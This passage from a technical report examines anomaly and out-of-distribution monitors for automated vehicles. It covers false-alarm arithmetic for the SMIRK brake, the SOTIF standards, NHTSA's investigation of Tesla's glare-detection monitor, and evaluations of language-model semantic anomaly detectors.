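| One a minute | 0.17% | 97% | 83% | 14% |
| One an hour | 0.003% | 99.9% | 98% | 51% |
| One in 100 hours | 0.00003% | 99.997% | 99.9% | 84% |

When set to allow one false alarm in 100 hours, the monitor accepts nearly all frames from the two nearer groups. It also accepts most frames from the group at d = 4, although it rejected nearly all of that group at the 5% setting.

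Consecutive frames are not independent, so false alarms come in bursts, which makes the target slightly easier to meet. If each burst lasts 20 frames, 1,800 alarms an hour amount to 90 episodes, and a target of one episode in 100 hours allows a false alarm rate of about 6 per million frames. At that rate, the monitor would still accept 99% of the frames at d = 2. To be 95% confident that the monitor meets the target, a developer would need about 300 hours of familiar driving without a false alarm.

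SMIRK avoids most of these false alarms because its detector checks frames only when the radar reports an imminent collision. Suppose that happens once an hour and lasts the full four seconds. The detector then checks 40 frames an hour instead of 36,000, and a 5% false-alarm rate produces two false alarms. But each one may cancel braking for a real person, so a rate that produces few false alarms per hour can still be too high per pedestrian encountered.

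### What standards ask for

When SMIRK fails to brake for a road worker, no part of it is broken, so the older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, is of little help. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as those caused by a specification that overlooks something or by components that work as designed but do not perform well enough. According to ISO, the guidance covers design, verification, validation and what a manufacturer has to do once the vehicles are in operation. ISO 21448 has been due for revision since October 2025.

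ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely, with the aim of reducing the unsafe ones, both known and unknown. An OOD detector seems suited to the unknown ones, but the standard gives little help in judging whether a detector is good enough. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, counts 103 risk-reduction methods in the standard and finds no explanation of how to evaluate a safety measure for a neural network. Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's detector, proposes the trade-off between risk and coverage as one way to evaluate such a measure. Developers would still have to choose the acceptable risk themselves, as SMIRK's did with their 7% limit.

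ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of AI components. Henriksson made the same complaint about it while it was still in preparation, so the complaint may not apply to the published version.

### Uses before the car is on the road

Hodge and colleagues review the whole life of an autonomous system and find several uses for OOD detection in a safety case besides raising alarms at runtime. During data collection, a detector can reveal parts of the ODD that the training images barely cover, and so support or undermine the claim that the data are complete. During testing, it can show where the model has learned too little, and its results can form part of the release criteria. After deployment, repeated alarms can be a reason to retrain the model and revise the safety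 case.

These uses seem easier to defend than a runtime veto. They don't require a decision within a tenth of a second, and a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time. If SMIRK's developers had treated the rejected road worker as a gap in the training data, they could have added people in work clothes and trained again. Engineers can also narrow the ODD in response to such a gap, but a pedestrian brake's ODD can hardly exclude road workers.

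Hodge and colleagues want the detector itself to have measurable requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate. SMIRK has numerical limits for the whole pedestrian-recognition component but none for how often the detector may reject a real person. Hodge and colleagues also note that reconstruction error, the score SMIRK uses, is less accurate near the boundary of the training distribution. Combining it with a Mahalanobis distance can improve accuracy.

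They also argue that a detector should ignore unfamiliar details that don't matter for the task. Their example is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and should work normally under a black one. Clothing is similarly irrelevant to an emergency brake, but an autoencoder scores every pixel in the box alike and cannot account for the fact that a person in strange clothes is still a person.

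### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Clausthal University of Technology in which an unfamiliar scene has the opposite effect and can stop the car. The design has two monitors for automated vehicles. The function monitor compares the objects that several perception models report within a zone around the car, which grows with the car's speed. The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to check whether the camera image resembles the training data. If the image does not, the car is supposed to make an emergency stop or switch to a simpler perception system without AI, which groups lidar points and classifies them by size and shape.

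The evaluation consists of two staged scenes in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3, although the paper's abstract refers to "extensive vehicle testing". In one scene, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the way. The camera model classified the box as a truck and the lidar model did not assign it to any vehicle class, so the function monitor stopped the car. In the other, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and triggered an emergency stop.

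The second scene is a near input because a person lying down belongs to a known class. SMIRK's tests include no inputs of this kind, and its requirements exclude this case. A single success is encouraging, but it gives no detection rate, and Aslam and colleagues report no false alarm rate either. The false alarm rate matters because every false alarm could stop the car in traffic, and at 1,800 an hour the car could not drive at all.

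After the first encounter, Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model with the recorded images. The model then recognized the person, and the monitor raised no alert. This shows that recording and retraining works for a scene the system has already encountered. They did not test whether the retrained model would recognize another person lying on another road.

They describe their evaluation as qualitative and acknowledge that they tested each monitor separately. They have not yet validated the switch to the simpler perception system, which is central to the claim that the car could keep driving safely after an alarm. The function monitor's majority vote is also untested, because the car had only two perception models. Two models that disagree cannot form a majority, so stopping was the only cautious choice. The group plans quantitative tests of the full system on public roads.

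## Tesla's camera degradation detection under federal investigation

Since 2021, Tesla cars with the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD) have used a monitor for degraded camera images on public roads. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. The monitor is supposed to detect when the camera images are no longer good enough and warn the driver. It has the same task as an OOD detector, but it cannot be called one in the technical sense because Tesla has not published how it works. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether the monitor fails at this task.

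The few public clues suggest a classifier trained on named conditions. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA mentions a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many of their training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, where Tesla set the classification threshold, and what typical examples of each triggering condition look like. These questions would suit a network trained on labelled examples of bad visibility, which would be closer to the failure predictors trained on known errors than to a familiarity score. But this is a guess from NHTSA's questions, and the real design may be different.

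### From radar to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward radar. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the company dropped the radar in May 2021 and its ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed at the time and ordinary radar added more noise than signal. Radar works in sun glare and through most fog and dust. Without it, FSD depends entirely on visible light to see the road. Tesla developed the degradation detector as part of the switch to cameras alone and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

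The crash that led to the investigation happened in Arizona in November 2023, on the 27th according to state police and the 28th according to NHTSA. CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* gives the police account. Two vehicles had collided on Interstate 17 just after 5 p.m., and a Toyota stopped so that two people could get out and help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit the Toyota and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman, who died. The police did not charge the Tesla's driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. Carscoops reports that the car's own video shows direct sunlight obscuring the road before the impact.

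Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA records both dates but draws no conclusion from them. On October 17, 2024, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The evaluation covered four crashes in glare, fog or dust and about 2.4 million vehicles. Its broad question was whether FSD's "engineering controls" reacted properly to poor visibility.

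On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The closing summary of the first phase, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, including the fatal one. The document that opened the new phase covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for analysis. By then NHTSA had also narrowed the alleged defect to the monitor itself, which it suspects fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

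The letter of questions followed on July 2, with 24 requests and a deadline of August 12. No answer from Tesla has become public. The investigation still appeared to be open on December 5, 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) discussed it without mentioning a recall or a closure. That article was generated by AI and is weak evidence.

### Missed conditions and late alerts

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency does not say how many of the nine crashes involved each failure. The counts matter because a monitor that never detects glare needs better detection, while one that detects it a second before impact may only need to act sooner.

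Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where the monitor again missed the problem or warned too late. In each crash, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The planning software can't distinguish a car hidden by glare from an empty road. A monitor that checks only detected objects, like the model-scope monitor on the runway, would have had no object to check.

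Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update it began in June 2024 "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, and Tesla apparently did not claim even that much for the other six. NHTSA is concerned about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

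The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, mentions numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes.

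NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints behind the engineering analysis. Failures could still have gone unreported, because a driver who would notice a car braking for nothing has no reason to notice a missing alert unless a crash follows.

### Glare is a familiar condition

Glare, fog and dust are easy-to-foresee hazards that NHTSA calls "relatively common during vehicle operation". Foreseeing them evidently did not ensure that Tesla's monitor would detect them.

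One reason could be that the name of a condition covers a wide range of intensities. "Fog" includes both the dense artificial fog that Schmidt and colleagues' monitor detected almost every time and the light fog that it mostly missed. A developer who has listed fog as a known condition still has to decide how much fog should trigger the alarm, and at what speed.

A true OOD detector might have done no better with glare. Tesla's customers drive towards a low sun every day, so a training set drawn from their cars probably contains many images of glare. A familiarity score could then correctly rate such an image as ordinary even though the car ahead is invisible in it. More training data would make this worse, because each added glare image would make later ones more familiar. The perception model might learn to detect vehicles in some of these images, but not in those where glare hides the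 vehicle completely.

NHTSA avoids this difficulty in its letter by defining reduced visibility by its effect. The term covers airborne matter or light that keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead, and that the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness can fall outside the definition because wipers and headlights deal with them. The definition resembles Guérin and colleagues' proposal that a monitor should flag a model's errors.

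The cause of the missed detections is unknown, so it is uncertain how far the Tesla case supports any of this. The monitor may have had too few examples of strong glare, its threshold may have been too lenient, or Tesla may have deliberately made it less sensitive. NHTSA asks about changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including whether they led to more missed detections. There is a clear reason to make such changes, since even a small error rate per frame can produce many false alarms an hour.

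The agency's decisions suggest that it takes missed warnings more seriously than needless braking. On the day it sent the letter, it closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

### How early an alert has to come

An alert can be correct and still be useless. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, the driver needs r seconds to respond, and the car then brakes with deceleration a. It travels v·r before braking and v²/(2a) while braking. Dividing the sum by v gives the time before impact at which the alert has to come:

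T = r + v / (2a).

At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), with r = 3 seconds and a = 7 m/s², T is 5.4 seconds, or about 180 metres of travel at that speed. The table shows what happens if the alert comes later. The 3-second value for r is an assumption, and a distracted driver could easily need longer.

| Alert before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 5.4 seconds | 0 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 48 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 91 km/h |
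| 3 seconds or less | 120 km/h |

A delay of less than two and a half seconds is enough to turn a safe stop into a crash at full speed. AUROC and FPR95 do not measure this delay because they treat each image separately. The SelfOracle preprint's four-second rule would count the last-moment alerts in the crashes NHTSA is investigating as misses.

NHTSA asks Tesla to break the delay into three stages: the time from when a visibility problem first comes into view until the system recognizes it, the time from recognition until the system alerts the driver, and the time from the alert until FSD disengages. Measures against false alarms can lengthen the first stage. For example, if a monitor averages two seconds of video before flagging a problem, a driver who needs 5.4 seconds of warning loses two of them.

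A monitor could gain some time by reacting to the loss of visibility before any obstacle is near. Under the same assumptions, a car whose cameras can make out a stopped vehicle only 50 metres ahead has to travel at 46 km/h or less to stop in time. The useful comparison is between the distance the car can see and the distance it needs to stop at its current speed. A familiarity score measures neither distance and would be the same for a given image at 30 km/h and at 120 km/h. NHTSA has requested FSD's maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which would show how far the car can see in each condition.

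The driver's response time also depends on how noticeable the alert is. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why and provide any tests of the effect on drivers. It also wants Tesla to assess public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has little reason to watch the road more closely when fog appears. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

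The agency had raised a related concern in 2025 about a feature that seemed to encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Tanya Topka, who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, warned Tesla in an email about drivers relying too heavily on a partially automated system. She pointed out that Tesla's own manuals require drivers to stay attentive at all times. If a drowsy driver needed six seconds instead of three, the alert in the example above would have to come 8.4 seconds ahead, about 280 metres from the obstacle.

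Even an attentive driver may be unable to help in glare. On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk compared a car's cameras and neural networks with human eyes and brains and concluded that "the same strengths and weaknesses will be present". If he is right, a handover in low sun gives control to a driver who has the same trouble seeing. The Arizona driver, who had the sun in their eyes, was in roughly this position. Slowing the car automatically would help in such a case whether or not the driver could see. NHTSA asks what braking or steering FSD performs when it disengages.

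### Photon counting, new cameras and a document about radar

Tesla's main public response came on the same 2025 call, when, according to NHTSA, the company said it had developed a breakthrough "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The phrase seems to mean that the network receives the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve detail that ordinary processing discards in very bright areas. But they can't recover detail where the sensor is saturated, or restore contrast that fog or dust has removed before the light reaches the lens.

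The claim about photon counting concerns seeing through glare, not detecting when the cameras have failed. If the claim is true, glare will blind the cameras less often, but FSD will still need a monitor to detect when they can't see. That monitor may also need a new threshold once the images change, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted it. Tesla has published no test results that establish how well photon counting works.

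Tesla also points to newer hardware. On the April 2026 earnings call, Musk said that the company "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the filings referred to older vehicles, according to MarketBeat. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* instead describes the change as one made to the cameras on those older vehicles. Tesla added that it continues to work with NHTSA. New cameras may well help, but the engineering analysis includes cars up to model year 2026, so the agency has not accepted that only older cars are affected.

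NHTSA is also interested in an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it calls particularly relevant to the detector's design changes and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek believes the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. That is plausible, but the document is not public and its title is the only evidence. A working radar could have detected the stopped vehicle directly, and its disagreement with the cameras could have revealed that they had missed something.

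### Nine crashes do not give a miss rate

NHTSA's nine cases are consistent with both an excellent monitor and a very poor one. The monitor's miss rate is the share of episodes with badly degraded cameras in which it gives no timely warning. Calculating it would require counting the episodes in which the monitor warned the driver and nothing happened, which crash records don't include. In a million episodes with badly degraded cameras, a monitor that missed 0.1% of them would leave nine crashes if 0.9% of the misses led to a crash. A monitor that missed half of them would also leave nine if only 18 in a million misses led to a crash.

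Total mileage does not help much either. According to MarketBeat, a Tesla representative said on the April 2026 call that customers had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD. Nine crashes in that distance would be roughly one per billion miles, but most of those miles were presumably driven in good visibility, and the crash count is probably incomplete. The crashes do show that the monitor can fail in ordinary conditions with fatal results, and a defect investigation can proceed on that evidence without a crash rate.

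NHTSA has asked Tesla for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for both versions of the Vision Failsafe, along with their thresholds. Outsiders will probably never see these figures. Tesla's entire answer to a follow-up question in 2025 was confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked to keep data about eight incidents secret because the data reveal how its software works and what it can do. It had made a similar request about 22 incidents in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). Tesla also blacks out the crash description and software version in nearly all its crash reports, Electrek found, so outsiders cannot tell which version of the detector a car had when it crashed. The lawsuit over the Arizona death might have made some of this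 information public, but Tesla settled it on undisclosed terms.

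## Language models that judge whether a scene is unusual

Tesla cars have failed in situations that few engineers would have anticipated. The driver assistance disengaged behind a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and cars braked for a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard. The perception was arguably correct in both cases, since the traffic lights were real and the picture did show a stop sign. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such scenes semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of individually familiar things. Unlike semantic shift, they need not involve any new class, so a familiarity score may not flag them.

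People understand immediately that traffic lights on a truck don't control traffic. Elhafsi and colleagues tried to get a large language model, a network trained on large amounts of text, to make the same judgement. Their monitor needs neither examples of failures nor access to the perception model's training data.

### From image to text to verdict

Twice a second, an object detector called OWL-ViT searches the camera image for matches to phrases from a prepared vocabulary, which combines objects with places such as "near the road". The language model gets a list of the matches and a fixed prompt with four questions about each one: is it common on the road, can it influence the car, can the car drive safely near it, and could it cause an unsafe manoeuvre? The model then classifies each item, and then the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. The prompt includes a worked example in which a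 pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that a car might mistake for a green light.

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, where all the anomalous scenes made the car stop in unsafe places. They compared it with two OOD detectors attached to an ordinary object detector. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other, SCOD, estimated how uncertain the object detector's output was, given its training data.

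| Scene | Language model | Language model, correct descriptions | SCOD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% caught | 100% | 13% | 31% |
| Traffic lights on a truck | 84% caught | 100% | 63% | 47% |
| Elephant, boat or other strange object | 100% caught | 100% | 7% | 67% |
| False alarms on normal observations | 22% | 8% | 7% | 21% |

The scoring is generous because one alarm at any time while the anomaly is in view counts as a success, while false alarms count per observation. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten observations, the same as the language model's overall detection rate. But the Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false alarm rate and caught only 48% of anomalies, so the scoring rule is unlikely to explain the language model's lead.

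The false alarms are a bigger problem. At two observations a second, a 22% false alarm rate amounts to nearly 1,600 false alarms an hour. The rate was 46% on ordinary drives past working traffic lights. OWL-ViT caused most of the false alarms, for example by describing a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. Even with correct descriptions from the simulator, the monitor would raise almost 600 an hour.

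Some errors came from the language model itself. It flagged "a building by the road" because the building might block the view, and it accepted a stop sign on a billboard because cars should obey stop signs. Both verdicts reversed when the researchers changed the order of the items in the list. They used text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

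Correctly identifying a scene as unusual may also be of little help in predicting failure. In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while a similar-looking object, such as a spatula with a purple head, lay nearby. The language model flagged 83% of failed runs and 90% of successful ones. Its flags mostly matched people's judgement of which objects were confusing, but they did not predict which runs would fail.

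### A fast check and a slow one

The car keeps moving while a language model reasons through a list of questions. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the work between a fast check for anything unusual and a slower judgement of whether it is dangerous.

For the fast check, a language model converts the scene description into an embedding e, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor compares it with stored embeddings e_i from earlier, trouble-free operation. In the simplest version, the familiarity score is the highest cosine similarity,

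s(e) = max_i (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖).

The score is 1 if the same description has occurred before. The threshold accepts 95% of the stored descriptions when the monitor compares each with all the others.

If the score is too low, a larger language model reads the description and decides whether to continue or which fallback to use. In a text-only test with an imaginary air taxi, GPT-4 ordered a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. While the larger model runs, the planner chooses only movements that keep the available fallbacks possible, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the chosen landing area. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the larger model's delay reached it in 23% of flights.

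That guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within a time limit, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. On a computer small enough for a drone, describing the scene and computing a small model's embedding took about 0.05 seconds in total. The slow step ran on remote servers and took 3.1 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds and 262 metres in 18.9 seconds. Newer hardware and models can shorten this delay, but a car also has to cope with a poor network connection.

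A false alarm is less disruptive in the two-stage design, but it still makes the car drive cautiously while the slow step runs. Suppose the fast check runs ten times a second and wrongly flags 5% of observations, independently of one another. An alarm would then come after two seconds on average. Each one triggers 3.1 seconds of reasoning, so the car would drive cautiously about 60% of the time. In practice, false alarms come in bursts, so the share would be lower. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the monitor could learn from harmless anomalies so that they do not trigger the slow step again.

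They also tested the fast check on Elhafsi and colleagues' driving scenes, this time scoring individual observations. Mistral is a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and CLIP computes embeddings directly from the image.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings, correct descriptions | 95% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings, correct descriptions, new routes | 96% | 19% |
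| CLIP embeddings | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings, new routes | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-4V, step-by-step reasoning on the image | 89% | 10% |

Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to 70% when it was given OWL-ViT's real output instead of correct descriptions. In the rows for new routes, the stored drives left out the routes on which anomalies occurred. CLIP then flagged more than half of the normal observations, because its embeddings reflect appearance as well as meaning and an unfamiliar street looks different from the stored ones.

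### Vision-language models as driving monitors

Vision-language models take both an image and a question, so they don't need a separate detector to describe the scene first. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on CARLA images with the same kinds of anomaly. They compared it with a detector that checks each object's DINOv2 features against those from normal drives.

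| Scene | GPT-4o: frames caught | GPT-4o: false alarms | DINOv2: frames caught | DINOv2: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange objects | 62% | 8% | 37% | 18% |
| Traffic lights on a truck | 30% | 6% | 54% | 17% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12% | 3% | 17% | 11% |

GPT-4o did best on obvious cases, such as an elephant on the road, and missed most frames with a stop sign on a billboard. The contrast with Elhafsi and colleagues' 94% comes partly from scoring each frame separately. Ronecker and colleagues also blame the simulator's artificial look and the small number of examples in the prompt. They expect more examples to help but think it is infeasible to represent every possible anomaly.

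Tests on simulated scenes don't show how well such monitors work on real streets. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) proposes structured reasoning as a safeguard for real driving data. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) collected twelve documented failures. Some involved salt lines that resembled lane markings or a police officer directing traffic by hand. They passed OWL-ViT's descriptions to four language models.

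Most verdicts were "anomaly", but the reported confidence varied widely. For a car covered with a picture of cyclists, three models gave 5% to 10% and the fourth gave 90%. The test contained no ordinary scenes, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have got a perfect score. OWL-ViT's vocabulary also included phrases written for these failures, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". The test therefore shows little about anomalies that nobody has described beforehand.

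Newer monitors judge the car's behaviour instead of how unusual the scene is. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* that a car can respond well or badly to the same strange scene. Their vision-language model first predicts the right action from video that stops before the outcome. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, it caught 77% of inappropriate actions and raised false alarms on 12% of appropriate ones. A one-step version caught 54%, with 7% false alarms. The comparison measures error better than strangeness does, but the monitor can't raise an alarm until the car has begun to act.

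*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares the raw output of two models, Qwen and Cosmos, with a score learned from their internal features. On unseen CARLA scenarios, the raw output identified fewer than 5% of unsafe cases for Qwen and about 39% for Cosmos. The learned score, with calibrated thresholds, identified 90% and 88%. The features evidently contained information about danger that was missing from the models' answers. However, learning the score required examples labelled safe and unsafe, so this monitor also depends on known failures. Its statistical guarantee is weaker in practice because consecutive frames are correlated and the new scenarios differ from the calibration data.

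### Common objects that the models overlook

A monitor can hardly judge an object it fails to recognize. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten vision-language models could tell if an image contained a given object. The images came from general photo collections and two driving datasets, Cityscapes and nuScenes, and most of the object categories were common, such as cars and pedestrians.

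Lin and colleagues found hard cases by using CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each label matched the image. An object counted as hard if its own label scored low or another label scored higher. Such objects are often a minor part of the picture or have an unusual shape. The table shows the accuracy of four of the tested models; guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Ordinary cases | Hard for one scoring model | Hard for both |
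|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% | 64% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B | 92% | 72% | 58% |

Lin and colleagues chose hard cases that related models had failed on, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. The questions also test recognition, not whether a model can judge that a scene is unusual. Today's best models are much stronger than the ones tested, but the smaller models in the table are closer in size to what a car could run on board.

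Step-by-step reasoning was not a reliable remedy, since it raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest cases from 64% to 73% but lowered GPT-4o's on ordinary cases from 92% to 78%. Missed objects matter most for driving, and a pedestrian at the edge of a busy street could easily be a hard case. LLaVA-NeXT, another of the ten models, found 84% of the objects in ordinary cases but only 41% in the hardest ones.

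### What a description leaves out

Language models have a clear advantage when a few words can explain what is wrong, as with a stop sign "on a billboard", because their training text contains a great deal about where things belong and what they are for. But a slight blur, a new image-processing setting or weak glare may not change the description of the scene at all. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred camera images and worn sensor mountings among the causes of covariate shift, and neither is likely to appear in a list of objects.

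The overlap bound from the image classifiers quantifies this loss. Suppose OWL-ViT describes a sharp and a slightly blurred version of each image, and the two descriptions differ for only 5% of the images. The total variation distance between the two distributions of descriptions is then at most 0.05, so any monitor that uses only the descriptions has an AUROC of at most about 0.55. If it accepts 95% of the sharp images, it must also accept at least 90% of the blurred ones. A more capable language model cannot improve on this, because the information is already missing from the text it receives.

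Even when the description does change, the change may not help. If blur makes OWL-ViT miss a pedestrian, "a car on the road, a tree, a pedestrian near the road" becomes "a car on the road, a tree", which still describes an ordinary street.

Elhafsi, Sinha, Ronecker, Loukas and their colleagues did not test slight blur, changed image processing or weak glare, though others may have. The closest evidence comes from Elhafsi and colleagues, who tested whether each monitor detected errors by the car's own object detector on normal drives. SCOD detected 80% of the errors, with false alarms on 46% of correct outputs. The language model detected 9%, with false alarms on 42%, which is far worse than random alarms at the same rate would have done. It worked from OWL-ViT's descriptions, which contained no information about what the car's detector had got wrong.

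The robot experiment gives a small example of how visual information is lost in words. The language model did not predict that a light brown hat would be confused with an orange bowl, because "light brown" and "orange" are different colours, but the two looked alike in the images. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that embeddings of descriptions do not respond to visual novelty. This explains why these embeddings have a lower false alarm rate on new routes, but it is a weakness when a visual change harms the perception model.

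One of Loukas and colleagues' twelve cases involved poor visibility. A curtain of water hid a pedestrian dummy, and all four language models called the scene an anomaly with 70% to 92% confidence. But the vocabulary included a phrase about tanker trucks spraying water across a road, so the description could include the cause of the poor visibility, whereas haze on the lens has no such visible cause.

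Giving the image directly to a vision-language model avoids losing information in a written description. CLIP's false alarms on new routes show that image embeddings retain some information about appearance, but they may not retain enough, since a fog monitor that used CLIP features accepted two thirds of the lightly foggy images. It would be worth testing a prompt that asks explicitly whether the image is blurred or hazy, but this requires specifying those conditions in advance.

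### Can a monitor cover conditions that nobody named?

These monitors have the advantage of not needing a complete list of hazards. GPT-4o flagged most frames with strange objects without a detector vocabulary. But developers' choices still limit what a monitor can detect. OWL-ViT can report only phrases from its vocabulary, and Elhafsi and colleagues observed that the language model's explanations often closely followed the examples in the prompt.

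Detection also depends on what the stored data cover. In Sinha and colleagues' text-only tests, accuracy rose steadily with the share of normal concepts covered by the stored descriptions. When the descriptions covered too few, the monitor could mistake a dangerous flock of birds for the familiar "flying bird". Ronecker and colleagues saw a related error with a simpler version of their detector. It sometimes flagged a Tesla Cybertruck, which was absent from the stored drives, but did not flag the traffic lights on it.

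If the features retained every detail of the image, every new street would differ from the stored ones in many harmless ways. So even with richer features, somebody has to decide which differences matter. That decision is an assumption about conditions nobody has met yet, of the kind the learnability theorems require.

A written operational design domain can limit the problem by keeping the car out of some places and weather. Hodge and colleagues point out that for a car meant to drive everywhere, the domain is the whole real world. No input is then outside the domain, so the monitor has to find the gaps in the model's training without using a domain boundary.

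Testing these monitors fairly is also difficult, because a researcher who chooses a test condition has already named it. The test would be fairer if outsiders chose the conditions after the developers had fixed the monitor and its threshold. The plan for Fishyscapes applied this idea to objects by using secret test images that changed over time. The driving scenes used by Elhafsi's, Sinha's and Ronecker's groups instead center on the same two publicized Tesla incidents, with some strange objects added.

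Publicized incidents are also a biased sample. People can easily describe a car braking for a billboard, but probably nobody will report a slightly blurred camera that makes a car detect pedestrians a little later. Tests built from these incidents therefore favour the anomalies that language models are best at recognizing. To find other anomalies, developers would have to look for unexplained drops in the perception model's accuracy, including in images that look normal to a person.
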